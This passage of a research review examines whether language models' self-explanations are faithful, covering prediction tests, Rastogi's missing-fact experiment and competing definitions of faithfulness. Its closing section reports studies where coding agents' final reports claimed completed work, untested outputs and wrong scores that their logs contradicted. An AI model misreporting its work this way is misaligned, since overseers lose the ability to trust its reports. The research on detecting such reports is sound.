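Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that existing methods can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations. Most of these methods change the input and check whether the answer changes. But a language model may give different answers to the same input, or change its answer when a comma is removed. It may also answer from general knowledge instead of the edited text, or change its answer because the edit made the text unnatural.

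Herrewijnen and colleagues set prediction tests aside in a footnote, but their objections can be applied to the study by Mayne and colleagues, which holds up fairly well. Mayne's group reran two models many times to measure inconsistency. Three versions of the prompt produced similar gains for Qwen 3 32B (26 to 30 percent). Most of the changed questions came from real records, which makes strange combinations less likely. The objection that asking for an explanation can alter the decision is harder to answer. Every prompt in the study asked for an explanation, so the results may not describe how the same models decide when nobody asks for one.

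They acknowledge that their objection about ignored input partly works against them. Suppose a model says it judged a review negative because of the word "awful", but still judges it negative without that word. The test may have worked and shown that the stated reason was wrong, unless another word was enough by itself to make the model judge the review negative.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations partly by whether they help people act, but they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. To know whether an explanation is faithful, users still need the kind of test the paper criticises. The paper also suggests treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, which avoids this problem when the person can check the facts. A doctor can assess an argument for a diagnosis whether or not it caused the model's answer. This approach is less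 useful to someone who wants to know why their robot vacuum stopped, because they need the actual cause.

### Supplying the missing fact

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, September 2026) tests stated reasons more directly. The candidates are answer options in quiz questions, each with a short profile. A model picks one option, then names a rival it ruled out and the fact missing from that rival's profile. Rastogi adds a sentence that supplies the fact and asks the question again from the start.

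An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is poor. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, and its stated reason was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi inserted a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film and cited the sentence. An irrelevant sentence about Chilean football had no such effect. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the model's choice, although it was a bad reason because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall* at all.

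To separate the effect of the fact from that of simply adding text, Rastogi also tried both sentences on an option the model hadn't mentioned. These are the numbers of items in which only one of the two sentences drew the choice to the edited option:

| Models and options | Edited option | Only the missing fact | Only the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three models, four options | Rejected rival | 25 | 7 |
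| First three models, four options | Unmentioned option | 17 | 6 |
| Second three models, four options | Rejected rival | 10 | 6 |
| Second three models, four options | Unmentioned option | 13 | 4 |
| First three models, six options | Rejected rival | 32 | 15 |
| First three models, six options | Unmentioned option | 22 | 5 |

The missing fact had more effect in every row, but only the first and last rows remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The last row's result depends on one model, and the difference in the first row is only 18 items out of about 380, or less than 5 percent. A low rate doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false, because an option can still be the worse choice after gaining the fact it lacked.

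The clearest result supports Herrewijnen and colleagues' worry about edits. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the rejected rival's profile than to the unmentioned option's (36 items against 9). Adding almost any text to the rival's profile can sometimes tip the decision, so without this control, a researcher could mistake the effect of adding text for proof that the reason mattered. The inserted facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, and the first row's result is weaker among the pairs that were closest in naturalness.

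Some errors can be found without asking the models a second question. When the models said a specific fact was missing, the profile already contained it about 32 percent of the time. All six are open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original decision, because asking again produces a new decision.

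### Where "faithful" means different things

Some of the disagreement about self-explanations would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Three groups of researchers use three definitions, and GPT-5.2's reason for going straight fares differently under each:

| Source | A faithful explanation | GPT-5.2's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Helps an observer predict related answers | Fails on the swapped version |
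| *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) | Mentions a factor if, and only if, it changed the decision | Fails if gender changed the choice, since it doesn't mention gender |
| *NeuroFaith* (2025) | Names concepts that influence the prediction inside the model | Could pass, if a dislike of swerving was one influence among several |

The second definition can also be used to train models. Researchers insert a piece of text into the question, record whether it changes the decision and whether the explanation mentions it, and reward the model when the two match. This teaches the model to report the influences that researchers thought to insert, but it may or may not teach the model to report others.

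Levy and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition and conclude that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation, while Mayne and colleagues make "a positive case" for self-explanations. The two conclusions are compatible because a text can leave out most of the model's computation and still help an observer avoid a third of their errors.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, May 2026) discusses what researchers may claim from such results. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible reason for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account tracks what produced the decision. The paper concerns models that explain human choices, and it treats a model's faithfulness to its own computation as a separate question. But one of its requirements also applies well to models that explain their own actions. Before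 crediting an explanation, researchers should check whether a weaker system, such as one that learns the answer and then makes up a reason, would pass the same test.

The borrowed explanations are almost exactly such a system, and they nearly passed. By Wang's standard, the average gain therefore shows mainly that the explanations are useful for prediction, and only the last few percentage points are evidence of anything more. Mayne and colleagues could accept this without changing their numbers, but they would have to stop using "faithful" for explanations that help with prediction, or say that they mean something weaker by the word than Wang means by "explanation".

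### What agents report and what the logs contain

An agent that works on software for an hour usually ends with a report of what it did. Researchers can check parts of that report against the log of the agent's commands and their results, which is a firmer standard than any available for a single answer.

*AgentSWE* (2026) compares final reports with the record of what happened for coding agents whose task is to create, improve or edit other agents. In the creation and improvement tasks, the record did not support nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as about 13 percent, but the pattern makes sense because a claim of success covers more that could be false. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported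 that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, though it had never run that version of the file. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

In the editing tasks, the researchers checked the claims that the finished agents made about their own actions as they ran. Of the 33 runs that delivered a result, 13 (39 percent) contained at least one claim that the logs or files contradicted. The share of individual claims contradicted would be lower, because one contradiction was enough to count a run.

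Many false reports start from something the agent really did. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reported "All clean" after a check whose output showed only that the run had finished, not whether it had found errors. The paper recommends showing the relevant log line next to each claim. It also recommends that handoff notes between agents list established results with their evidence and keep unfinished checks separate. Otherwise the next agent may treat "the check ran" as "the check passed" and build on it.

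We can't apply the percentages from single-answer tests to runs like these. Mayne and colleagues measured choices between two options, each with the whole question in view. In a long run, an action may depend on a file the agent read fifty steps earlier, and an agent that resumes a task may have to explain the action from its progress notes alone. We don't know whether explanations in such runs would remove a third of an observer's errors, or whether 7 percent of the explanations would be highly misleading. In long runs too, a reason can sound right but fail to predict what the agent would do if somebody changed the situation.

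A log can show that the bin was full and that the vacuum went home, but testing whether the full bin caused the vacuum to go home requires new runs that start just before the decision.
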